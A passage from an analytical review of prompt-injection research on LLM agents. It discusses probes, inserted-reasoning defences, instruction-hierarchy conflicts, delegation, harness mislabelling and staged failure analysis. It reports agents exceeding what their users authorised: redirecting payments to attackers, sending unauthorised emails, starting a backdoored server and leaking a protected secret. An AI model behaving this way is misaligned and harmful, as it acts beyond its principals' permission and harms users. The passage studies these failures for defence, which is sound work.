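Dong and colleagues then tried to find where the signal comes from. They replayed the same turns as plain text through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes on the base models scored 0.964 and 0.945. The researchers conclude that the signal comes from ordinary pre-training, and that later training only partly connects it to safe behaviour.

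The signal also weakens during a turn. In Qwen3-8B, the best probe scored 0.976 just before the response began, 0.935 after the model finished its reasoning and 0.794 after it wrote its tool call.

### What the model writes before it acts

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns on which the probe had correctly flagged an injection, to see what happens between the signal and the action. The turns came from 852 runs of Qwen3-8B in banking and travel, under the conditions where attacks worked best. GPT-5.4 sorted the turns into three groups based on the agent's reasoning and action in each turn, without seeing the rest of the run.

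| Reasoning and action on the flagged turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no risk and no conflict with the task | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognises the risk but takes no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Makes a defensive judgement and acts safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In the middle group, the agent writes that something is wrong but does nothing effective about it, which looks like the plainest form of authority failure. However, the group also includes turns on which the agent neither defended itself nor carried out the injection. The researchers report that a turn in the third group predicted the attack's eventual failure with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall. Those figures imply that about 142 of the other 494 turns, or 29%, belonged to runs in which the attack failed anyway.

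It is also unclear what the agent recognised. A remark about a conflict with the original task could keep a turn out of the first group, and three of the six attacks pose as a message from the user. If an agent wrote that its user had sent a second, conflicting request, GPT-5.4 might therefore count this as recognising the risk, even though the agent was wrong about who sent it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a run on the same benchmark in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. The agent mistook the planted instruction for a note from its user, wavered between the two tasks, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account.

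The 30.9% of turns with no mention of a risk, 26 of which had no written reasoning, are harder to classify. The probe is the only evidence that the model registered anything on those turns. The information may have been present in the activations without affecting what the model did next, which would differ from knowing that a rule's condition is met and ignoring the rule.

Independent evidence indicates that registering an injection and deciding how to respond are separate events. Jia and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B many times from the moment it first read an injection. When the model answered without written reasoning, 91% of the variation in whether it complied was already determined at that moment, compared with 62% when it reasoned first. The model discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied and in nearly half of those where it resisted. Dong and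 colleagues took their readings before their models began reasoning, so it makes sense that the same signal could come before compliance or resistance.

### A reminder placed in the model's reasoning

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose starting the model's reasoning for it. When the probe's score on a turn passes 0.5, software inserts a few first-person sentences at the start of the reasoning. They state that the model has just seen untrusted tool content, that it must not carry out any task from that content, and that it will return to the user's request. The model continues from there, and the insertion stays on for the next three turns.

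The researchers tested this on the eight hardest combinations in banking and travel. They also measured the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed when there was no attack, which the table shows in brackets after the attack success rate.

| Model | No defence | Rule in system prompt | Reminder on every tool result | Inserted reasoning, every turn | Inserted reasoning, when probe fires |
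|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% (65.6%) | 38.8% (72.2%) | 18.2% (68.0%) | 3.6% (54.3%) | 2.9% (69.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% (93.8%) | 31.2% (92.8%) | 7.6% (90.7%) | 2.7% (82.6%) | 3.0% (88.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% (92.4%) | 3.4% (92.4%) | 0.1% (89.0%) | 0.0% (82.4%) | 0.0% (89.7%) |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% (70.6%) | 26.3% (65.9%) | 15.0% (66.3%) | 7.0% (56.0%) | 7.0% (66.8%) |

Dong and colleagues take the large drops as support for the gap, arguing that the signal becomes useful once reasoning connects it to the next action. This is hard to accept, because inserting the reasoning on every turn, without using the signal, protects the agents about as well. The probe's advantage is that it leaves most clean turns alone, which lets Qwen3-8B complete 69.1% of its ordinary tasks instead of 54.3%.

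The inserted sentences also tell the model both where the text came from, which would correct a perception failure, and what the model may not do, which would correct an authority failure. The perception account can even explain why the sentences work so well, because Ye and colleagues found that models readily act on anything that reads like their own reasoning.

The rule in the system prompt separates the two explanations better, because it doesn't identify the planted sentence and the model has to work out which text the rule covers. Adding the rule cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 3.4%. That model could evidently already recognize most of the injections, but had lacked a sufficient reason to disregard them. It may still have recognized them because they looked like attacks rather than because of their source. The rule helped much less on Qwen3-8B, and on Qwen3.5-2B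 the rate went from 7.7% to 8.0%. The smaller models may have failed for a different reason, or may be worse at applying rules.

Among 4,260 runs across five settings of the probe's threshold, the researchers found 108 in which the agent did what the attacker wanted despite the inserted reasoning. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The agent reasoned only about restaurants and chose a suitable one, but its next action was to email an outside address. This is a realisation failure, which neither explanation covers.

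### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Conflicts between a system prompt and a user test how well a model ranks instructions by authority. They involve no deception, because each instruction is under its proper tag. They are not injections, since the user has real authority, though less than the developer. But if a model handles these conflicts badly, its trouble with injections may come more from ranking instructions poorly than from mistaking who wrote them.

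*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with pairs of contradictory demands, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. When given only one of the demands, the six models, all from 2024, met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt made one demand and the user made the opposite one, the average share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

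The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. The share of replies that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen-7B to 20.3% for Llama-70B. Even in those replies, Llama-70B followed the user more often than the system (37.7% to 30.7%). But when GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict, it followed only the user in just 0.7% of replies and satisfied neither side in more than half. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. If they are right, noticing a conflict helps only a model that has also learned whose instructions take priority, as the authority account would predict.

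They then asked whether models respond to kinds of authority common in ordinary writing. They put both demands in one user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, one to the journal *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a large majority of experts and the other to a minority. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one demand.

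| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies learned in pre-training influence models more than the system and user roles do. The comparison with the first column supports this, but the absolute scores are less impressive. Each demand carried each label equally often, so a model that ignored the labels should score about 50%. Against that baseline, Qwen-7B barely responded to the executive label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern and the blog more than half the time. Only the label citing a majority of experts clearly moved all three models in the expected direction.

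Other work on social cues is mixed. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied wrong hints about medical questions, attributed to people of varying expertise, and report that models put an authority's word above the evidence. But *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that describing a partner's credentials had almost no effect, with a 6% asymmetry that could easily be chance. Telling the model that it was the junior partner and should give the senior's judgement significant weight had a much larger effect. A model could also believe an expert about medicine without accepting that anyone has a right to command it.

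Stating the ranking explicitly also helped in the system–user conflicts. In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues labelled the two demands and stated which had priority. Llama-70B's obedience to the higher-priority demand rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when the statement was in the system message, and to 79.7% when it was in the user message. The models could apply a stated ranking but did not reliably infer one from the roles. This result fits both explanations. The models may have recognised the roles and given them too little weight, or they may have failed to recognise the roles from the tags but understood the priority when it was stated in words.

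### Conflicts that register without being resolved

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for these conflicts inside Llama-3.1-8B, using about 120,000 prompts that extended the earlier benchmark. For each prompt, Zeng calculated how much each instruction's words, through the model's attention, raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. Zeng counted a conflict as detected if one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it.

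By this measure the model detected 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, against 16.4% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. But the system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0%. The workshop abstract for *Who is In Charge?*, which puts the system–user detection rate at 17%, concludes that the model notices these conflicts but "lacks a stable rule to prefer the system".

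"Notices" may be too strong a word for this measurement. Two contradictory instructions will often push the first token in opposite directions in any model that reads both. This shows that each instruction has some influence, but it can happen without the model representing that the instructions conflict, let alone that one comes from a higher authority.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a more revealing behavioural test, using 41 pairs of contradictory demands that they wrote so a program could check the replies. All eight models they tested met the demands at least 94% of the time when each demand stood alone. When the demands conflicted, replies followed the system's demand 10% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for the best model, so the weak results from 2024 no longer describe all models.

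The researchers also put both demands in the user's message, then moved one into the system prompt. The move raised obedience to that demand by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Those negative numbers are good evidence for the authority account. If a model could not distinguish the system prompt from the user's message, moving an instruction between them should make little difference. The move did affect the Llama models, but in the wrong direction, as if they ranked the system below the user. However, the move also takes the instruction out of the latest message and further from the reply, so a model that favours whatever it read most recently would produce the same numbers without representing roles.

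Gemma-3-27B could detect conflicts between instructions but had no ranking to resolve them. It commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its replies, more than any other model, yet moving a demand into the system prompt changed its obedience by only 2 points. The input format is probably the cause. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, and its software joins the system text to the user's message, so no tags marked the instructions as coming from different people.

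### Predicting which side will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B because it rarely follows the system prompt. A linear probe on activations at the last token before the reply predicted whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on replies that followed the system prompt and replies that followed the user, so guessing gives 0.5. Much of the outcome can be predicted without the activations, because the model almost always follows some demands over their opposites. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each prompt and which side made which demand reached 0.80, so the activations add 17 points. The same method reached 0.951 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b.

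This shows that the choice can be read from the model's internal state before the reply begins, but not that the model knows the system's instruction should win. A probe that predicts obedience to the user detects something about the model's next action, and the researchers say that a model capable of both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere. Zeng's probes, which predicted the winner with an AUROC above 0.89, have the same limitation, because a model that confused the two speakers would also have an internal state that predicts its reply.

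In a steering experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether they could change the outcome as well as predict it. They chose four of the conflicts, fitted a probe to each, averaged the four directions and added the result to the activations at layer 12. The share of replies that followed the system rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, after they excluded broken output such as endless repetition. Before that exclusion, another direction they tried reached 27.6%, but 98.3% of its replies were stuck in loops. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 15.6%, which suggests that a direction can predict the outcome very well and still do little to change it.

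Even the successful direction is hard to interpret as increasing deference to the system prompt. In two of the conflicts, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, steering worked when the system prompt contained one of the demands and failed when it contained the other. A push towards a particular format or tense would produce that pattern. In the other two conflicts, steering worked whichever demand the system prompt contained, which is better evidence that it favours the system prompt. The checking program also wrongly scored one steered reply as obeying a demand for the present tense, when the reply had avoided the past tense by switching to the future.

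The researchers labelled their training examples by whose instruction won, so the direction could work either by giving the system's text more weight or by making the model represent that text more distinctly as the system's. Zeng's attempt at steering had even less to do with rank. It used the difference between activations in majority conflicts and in system–user conflicts. In a test on a single question, it shortened the replies whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Steering in random directions had some of the same effects.

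### What the exposure signal is about

The exposure probes of Dong and colleagues detect a signal that is present before the model acts and does not depend on the action's outcome. This makes them more relevant to the authority account than probes that predict which instruction the model will follow. A probe trained to predict whether the attack would succeed was weaker, at 0.825 to 0.891 on held-out data. But Dong and colleagues did not train the exposure probes to detect where a text comes from.

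Most turns in the probe's training data follow a tool result, whether or not that result contains an injection, so the tool tag cannot separate the two groups. The probe has to rely on the content, such as a command among hotel reviews or bank transactions. It might respond just as strongly if the real user typed the same command. A direct test would compare the probe's readings on identical commands placed in a user's message and in a tool result, but in this data the injections are always in tool results.

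Two further findings suggest that the signal reflects a text's content more than the acting agent's interpretation of it. The signal is also present in base models, which have not yet been trained to obey a user or distrust a tool. And when the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the records of other models' runs, a probe on Qwen3-8B detected the injections about as well as probes on the models that had acted. A model that only reads the record therefore has much the same information as the agent. The agent could have that information without it affecting its choice.

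The paired statements described earlier provide the closest thing to evidence that a model can identify the source of an injected instruction. Qwen3-8B's best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive, and how strongly the model favoured it predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947, without help from the probe. Qwen3-8B is the least safe of the eight models, and when asked, it locates the instruction in a tool's output, much as the authority account would expect. However, the alternative statement was that the tool output contained no such directive, so the model never had to choose between the tool and the user as the source. The question itself may also have prompted the answer.

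The statements may also show what safer models do differently. In Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the statements that best matched the probe were about whether injected instructions were influencing the model's own planned response. Attacks on these three models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that the signal protects a model when it is tied to planning the next action. That would explain the knowledge–action gap. But these three models are also the largest of the eight, so their greater safety could come from anything else that improves with size or newer training.

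## The case that knowing the source does not settle what to obey

Both explanations assume that a planted request has a correct classification, which the agent either misses or disregards. A third view is that this assumption is doubtful, because whether a sentence is data or an instruction depends on what the user asked for, what the user has permitted, and whether the claims in the text are true. Knowing who wrote the sentence is therefore only part of what the agent needs to classify it.

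*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the fullest case that knowing the source of a message does not settle whether to obey it. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. An agent could know exactly who sent the email, and that the sender has no right to give it orders, and still not know whether to pay, because that depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored every such claim would be safe from false approvals but would also ignore genuine ones.

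### One email under two requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this idea on an email assistant that can send messages. In one scenario, a colleague in the contracts department writes that a draft supplier agreement is ready for sign-off, and that an automatic reply confirming receipt would be fine. The assistant should report that line if the user has asked for a summary of pending legal emails, but act on it if the user has asked it to confirm receipt of contracts. The words, the sender and the tool tag are the same in both cases, as in Kariyappa and Suh's example of the email about a release date.

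The researchers built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the assistant was already authorised to act, for instance under company policy. They tested every email under two user requests, one that allowed only reading and one that allowed replying. They compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model fine-tuned to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent a message.

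| User's request | Email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply allowed | Claims authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

By the researchers' standard, the first two rows should be zero and the last two close to 100%. Llama's behaviour changed with the request, but it still replied to about half of the emails it should only have summarised. The false claims of authorisation raised the reply rate by just four percentage points, so belief in those claims was not the main problem.

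SecAlign-70B did much worse than the model it came from. The researchers suggest that its training targeted familiar injection patterns, or was based on the assumption that outside text should never lead to action, which would conflict with a system prompt that sometimes allows it. Neither suggestion clearly explains why the training made the model send more replies. The standard is also debatable, since some of the neutral emails said an automatic reply was acceptable, and some users would not mind a polite acknowledgement.

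Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta trained to detect injections, failed to distinguish the emails with false claims from the neutral ones, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. This is unsurprising, because a filter that receives only the email has no information about what the user authorised.

### Authority that the user hands over

Under the Model Spec's delegation clause, a user can tell an agent to follow the steps in a document. An agent that always ignored instructions in tool output would fail at that task.

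*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that edits a model's activations on tool output. The paper excludes attacks in which the user or the system prompt has told the agent to follow a retrieved document. Russinovich calls obeying the document in such cases "arguably correct behavior" and classes the failure as one of "authority provenance, not role confusion". *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which presents a way of marking untrusted text, likewise reports that the attacks its method failed to stop were ones where the developer had explicitly asked the model to use the data as instructions.

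Delegation is often a matter of degree. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted an agent's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new address to put on file. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as paying a bill whose amount was in a file. The most open requests left the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, injections succeeded 43.3% of the time on the first kind of task, 63.9% on the second and 87.5% on the third. Success rates rose in the same order against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The tasks differed in other ways too, so delegation may not account for the whole increase. But an extra item on a to-do list comes from the page the user told the agent to obey, and knowing that doesn't tell the agent whether the user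 would want it done.

Trusted people can also ask for more than the user meant to allow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user let someone else direct the agent within a certain area of work, and that person then requested something outside it. When this was the person's first request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the person had first made between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of requests within the permitted area, so they had not just become reluctant to act. The sender was the same in both cases, but the agent had more evidence in the second about what the user meant to allow.

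In another test, a single message from a colleague contained two requests, only one of which the user had authorised. For example, the user might have authorised updating a tracker but not confirming a commitment to an outside vendor. GPT-5.2 did the unauthorised task in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. A source label could not have separated the two requests, because they came from the same person in the same message.

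### What "did not obey" can hide

If the right treatment of a passage depends on the task, an agent can go wrong by ignoring the passage as well as by obeying it. Suppose a user wants some product reviews translated into Spanish, and one review includes an instruction to disregard the others. A faithful translation includes that instruction. A model that leaves it out has resisted the injection but produced an incomplete translation, and the attack success rate measures only whether it resisted.

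Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, designed a test that separates these outcomes. In one example, the model has to list the universities named in a document that mentions two. The researchers insert a question asking which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has obeyed the inserted text. If it adds Stanford to the list, it has processed the text as data, and if it lists only the original two, it has suppressed it. The full test has 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. They score each model on two measures:

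security = 1 − share of examples obeyed

fidelity = 1 − share of examples suppressed

None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the best fidelity, at 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Giving models more room to reason raised security by up to 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged.

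Two defences with nearly equal security can also treat the data very differently. The next table shows this on Llama 3.1 8B for SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, which adds a few optimised tokens to the input. Rows do not add up to 100% because a model can process a question as data and also answer it, and some outputs fit no category.

| Defence | Obeyed | Suppressed | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
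| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

Hermon and colleagues looked separately at the examples that the undefended model had obeyed. With SecAlign, the model correctly processed 54.0% of them as data and suppressed 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it correctly processed 26.8% and suppressed 60.3%.

However, the fidelity score overstates how well undefended models preserve data. A model that only answers "California" has not suppressed the question in the sense the score measures, so the example counts towards its fidelity even though the user's list is missing. The last column is a better measure of how much data survived, and there SecAlign does better than no defence. Its gain in security therefore did not come from a net loss of data, whereas DefensiveTokens did have a net loss.

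Suppression was also common in agents. In 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every injection, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. The injections were fixed in advance, so these results do not show that the models would withstand adaptive attacks.

Hermon and colleagues also work out when an agent should drop a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of being hijacked and C_fid the cost of losing legitimate content. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping it is therefore better when

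α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as losing a legitimate passage, in which case the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service, losing a legitimate passage might be nine times as bad as a hijack, so the model should keep anything with up to a 90% chance of being an attack. The model cannot infer from the passage how bad each error would be, however well it identifies the source.

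Under the formula, a model can only keep the passage and risk obeying it, or drop it. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge a third option, keeping the content but giving it no authority. Their training experiment suggests that models can move towards this. They further trained the 8B SecAlign model to prefer processing a passage over suppressing it, and suppressing it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the training had left out, suppression fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model obeyed less than 1% of the inserted text. Its fidelity on these tasks was 83.2%, almost equal to the undefended model's 83.9%, according to Hermon, Gupta and colleagues' project page, *SecFid* (2026). Much of the trade-off therefore came from how developers had trained the defence.

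### Helpful instructions from outside

Agents need to follow many outside instructions. A checkout page may ask visitors to log in first, and an agent that refuses cannot buy anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that earlier tests rarely included such instructions, so a defence could look good by rejecting every outside instruction. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each with at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent has to deal with along the way.

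With no defence and no attack, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks. It completed none with a filter called ProtectAI and 10.0% with another called PIGuard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar losses. Li and colleagues attribute this to the filters' limited ability to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Agents also completed no tasks with CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything. This was mainly because every task required the agent to change its plan along the way, which is a separate problem from telling helpful and malicious instructions apart.

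SecAlign-70B did much better, completing 55.0% of tasks and carrying out 9.0% of the attacks. A model can evidently follow some instructions in tool output and reject most others. But the attacks followed a single well-known template, and the same model replied to 85% of neutral emails when the user had asked only for a summary. Rejecting a recognisable attack and staying within the user's request seem to be different abilities.

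Li and colleagues also point out that an instruction in a website's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review. A tool tag covers the whole page, so both get the same tag.

### Injection as deception

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier's site, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows who is speaking and knows that customers are entitled to give orders, but refuses the second request because no customer is entitled to the cash. In the essay's account, people weigh three kinds of context against one another: perceptual (what they see and hear), relational (who is asking) and normative (what is appropriate in the situation). The situation can also change which facts about the person asking matter, so that in a medical emergency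 it becomes relevant that a customer is a doctor.

The essay adds that people have an "interruption reflex". A worker who finds a request odd will stop and ask the manager, whereas a language model tends to decide for itself. The essay argues this by analogy and supports it with anecdotes about chatbots, not experiments. But it does identify a kind of mistake that neither a better sense of who is speaking nor a simple ranking of speakers would prevent.

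OpenAI reached a similar view from its experience with real attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective ones as increasingly like social engineering, or manipulating people through deception. In one example, a 2025 attack disguised as routine office correspondence succeeded in half of tests when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Filters usually miss such messages because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, "often without necessary context".

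OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much the worker can give away. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This kind of control works whether the model misidentified the source of an instruction, followed a stranger's instruction or acted on a plausible lie.

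The comparison with human deception has limits. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but The Decoder called the comparison misleading. Schneier's essay itself describes current models as far more gullible than people. OpenAI, however, expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does.

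Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more formal reason to expect some failures. Suppose the department head approved the refund in one case and the sender is lying in another, but the two cases look identical to the agent. The agent must then pay with the same probability, p, in both. It pays the fraudulent claim with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other. Identifying the source more accurately doesn't help, because the agent already knows who sent the email.

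A way to check, such as asking the department head, would help. The proof does not show that any particular agent will face two such situations, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The researchers argue informally that attackers can invent new claims faster than developers can provide checks.

### When the software changes the label

An injection can also succeed because text reaches the model with the wrong role tag. The harness, the program around an agent, assembles the model's input and assigns these tags. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the harnesses of six coding agents and found that when one instance of a model hands work to another, text from an untrusted file can reach the second instance as a user message, or even as part of its system prompt. The second instance reads the tag correctly, ranks the speakers correctly, and then obeys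 the text, as the instruction hierarchy requires.

In one comparison, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor, and refused. When the harness passed the same request to a second instance as a user message, that instance started the server. In another run, an automatic reviewer recognised the action as high-risk but allowed it because the record seemed to show that the user had approved it.

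The first instance also made a mistake in these attacks, since it followed the file's request to pass the task on. The comparison also suggests that the user tag influences this model considerably, which is in tension with Ye and colleagues' finding that tags matter little in smaller open models. But the instance that refused had inspected the server's code first, while the one that complied ran it directly, so the tag may not explain the whole difference.

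### How the other two explanations reply

Those who see prompt injection as a failure of perception can answer that judging context still requires knowing the source. An agent cannot tell whether the user authorised a reply unless it knows which words are the user's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results support this answer. They had an automated attacker repeatedly revise emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 96.7% of cases the agent eventually sent a message it should not have sent. Most often, the agent had mistaken an outsider's claim about the user's permission for the user's own statement. When the researchers instructed the attacker to avoid such claims and argue only that replying was appropriate, it rarely succeeded against the same model. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but some of those attacks broke the restriction.

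Some of the other cases also depend on the source once it is described more precisely. In *AgentDyn*, for example, the helpful instructions come from the site's owner, while the planted ones on its webpages arrive through advertising space. A model that represented the owner and the advertiser as different speakers would have much of the information required to decide which to follow. In the harness attacks, the software lost correct information about the source. This reply does not cover the colleague who makes two requests in one message, or the honest-looking refund claim, where the agent already has the source right.

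Those who see prompt injection as a failure of authority can reply that a rule about delegation is a rule about authority. "Follow the steps on this page" gives the page a limited right to direct the agent, and the agent must respect that limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as a way of getting round authorisation, and asks what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, separates who is entitled to direct an action from what actually changes a model's response. By that distinction, an assistant that answers an email it was only meant to summarise has let the email direct an action that the email was not entitled to direct.

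The test with two requests in one message supports this reply. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped doing the unauthorised task altogether, and GPT-5.2 did it in 12% of scenarios instead of 65%. A clearer statement of the limit changed the models' behaviour without giving them any new information about who was speaking.

But this reply makes "authority" cover much more than it does in the instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks speakers, and a ranking cannot determine which items on a delegated to-do list the user would endorse or whether a claimed approval is true. An agent would also need to work out what each permission covers and which claims to check. The running example is simpler because the user has delegated nothing to the page. Uploading the password file is clearly wrong, and the agent's failure still needs one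 of the other explanations.

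## At which stage models go wrong

When a model violates the instruction hierarchy, the perception explanation is that it went wrong in working out who asked for what, and the authority explanation is that it went wrong in deciding whom to obey. In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh proposed locating the error by checking each stage of the model's written reasoning.

### The three stages defined

Kariyappa and Suh treat an agent's input as a series of messages, each with a privilege level. The levels are strictly ordered, with "history" standing for earlier conversation:

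system > user > history > tool

A message can have an instruction component, which is the behaviour it calls for, and a data component, which the model should process without acting on. Both depend on the whole context C, as in the example of the email about a release date. Let I(C) be the set of all the instructions in the context. The active instructions, A(C), are the ones the model should follow:

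A(C) = I(C) without every i for which some j in I(C) outranks i and conflicts with i

An instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one if it breaks an explicit prohibition or goes beyond what the higher-ranked party authorised. The second condition applies to the agent with the webpage. Its user never mentioned the password file, so no instruction forbids uploading it, but the upload is outside the scope of a request for a summary. The upload is therefore excluded from A(C), and only the summary remains.

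When a response breaks the hierarchy, Kariyappa and Suh attribute the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that belongs in A(C). In a conflict resolution failure, the reasoning contains those instructions but reaches the wrong active set. In a realisation failure, the reasoning reaches the right set but the output violates it.

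### How the stages map onto the two explanations

Under the definitions, misattributing the source of an instruction is a failure of conflict resolution, so identification failures can't be equated with perception failures, or resolution failures with authority failures. Applied to the webpage, the definitions give the following.

| What the agent's reasoning shows | Stage, by definition | Explanation it supports |
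|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the user's request for a summary | Identification | Neither directly |
| It attributes the upload request to the user | Conflict resolution | Perception |
| It attributes the upload request to the page, and accepts it | Conflict resolution | Authority |
| It mentions both requests but sees no conflict | Conflict resolution | Either |
| It rejects the upload request, and the agent uploads the file | Realisation | Neither |

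The two explanations share a stage, and identification turns out to be about something else, namely losing track of a legitimate instruction.

The study's scoring makes the mapping even less clear. A second model answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's reasoning, and a failure counts as an identification failure if the reasoning misses either instruction or the conflict between them. This rule moves the fourth row of the table to identification and may also move the second. An agent that attributes both the summary request and the upload request to its user has no reason to identify a conflict, so its mistake about the source would be scored as an identification failure. The published shares for each stage therefore do not measure the shares of perception and authority failures.

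### Where three models failed

Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts between a system instruction and a later user message from an existing benchmark, IHEval, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. At each length, they tested 541 conflicts over rules such as letter case or word count, and 1,860 safety conflicts in which the user tried to bypass a protected instruction or extract protected text. Each instruction had the correct tag, so the study tests how models remember and rank instructions more than whether they mistake an instruction's source.

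Models generally broke the hierarchy more often as the gap grew, especially on the formatting rules. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at conflict resolution, but identification failures made up a growing share of its failures as the gap grew. Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted the same way, though it failed much less often.

The results were different for safety conflicts. Gemma complied at nearly every length. Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed somewhat more often as the gap grew, mostly at realisation. In one realisation failure, the system prompt contained a secret code and a rule that the response must not include it. The rule appeared in the model's reasoning, but its response restated the instructions in another form and included the code.

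The shift towards identification suggests that in the language test described earlier, Gemma lost track of the English-only rule and recovered it only when asked. The rule was one line in a longer system prompt, and when shown its own French reply, Gemma identified it as breaking the rule. Losing track of a rule resembles a perception failure because the model reasons from incomplete premises. But the missing premise is the developer's instruction, not the source of the text the model obeyed, so clearly tagging the later message would not supply it.

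### What remained after self-monitoring

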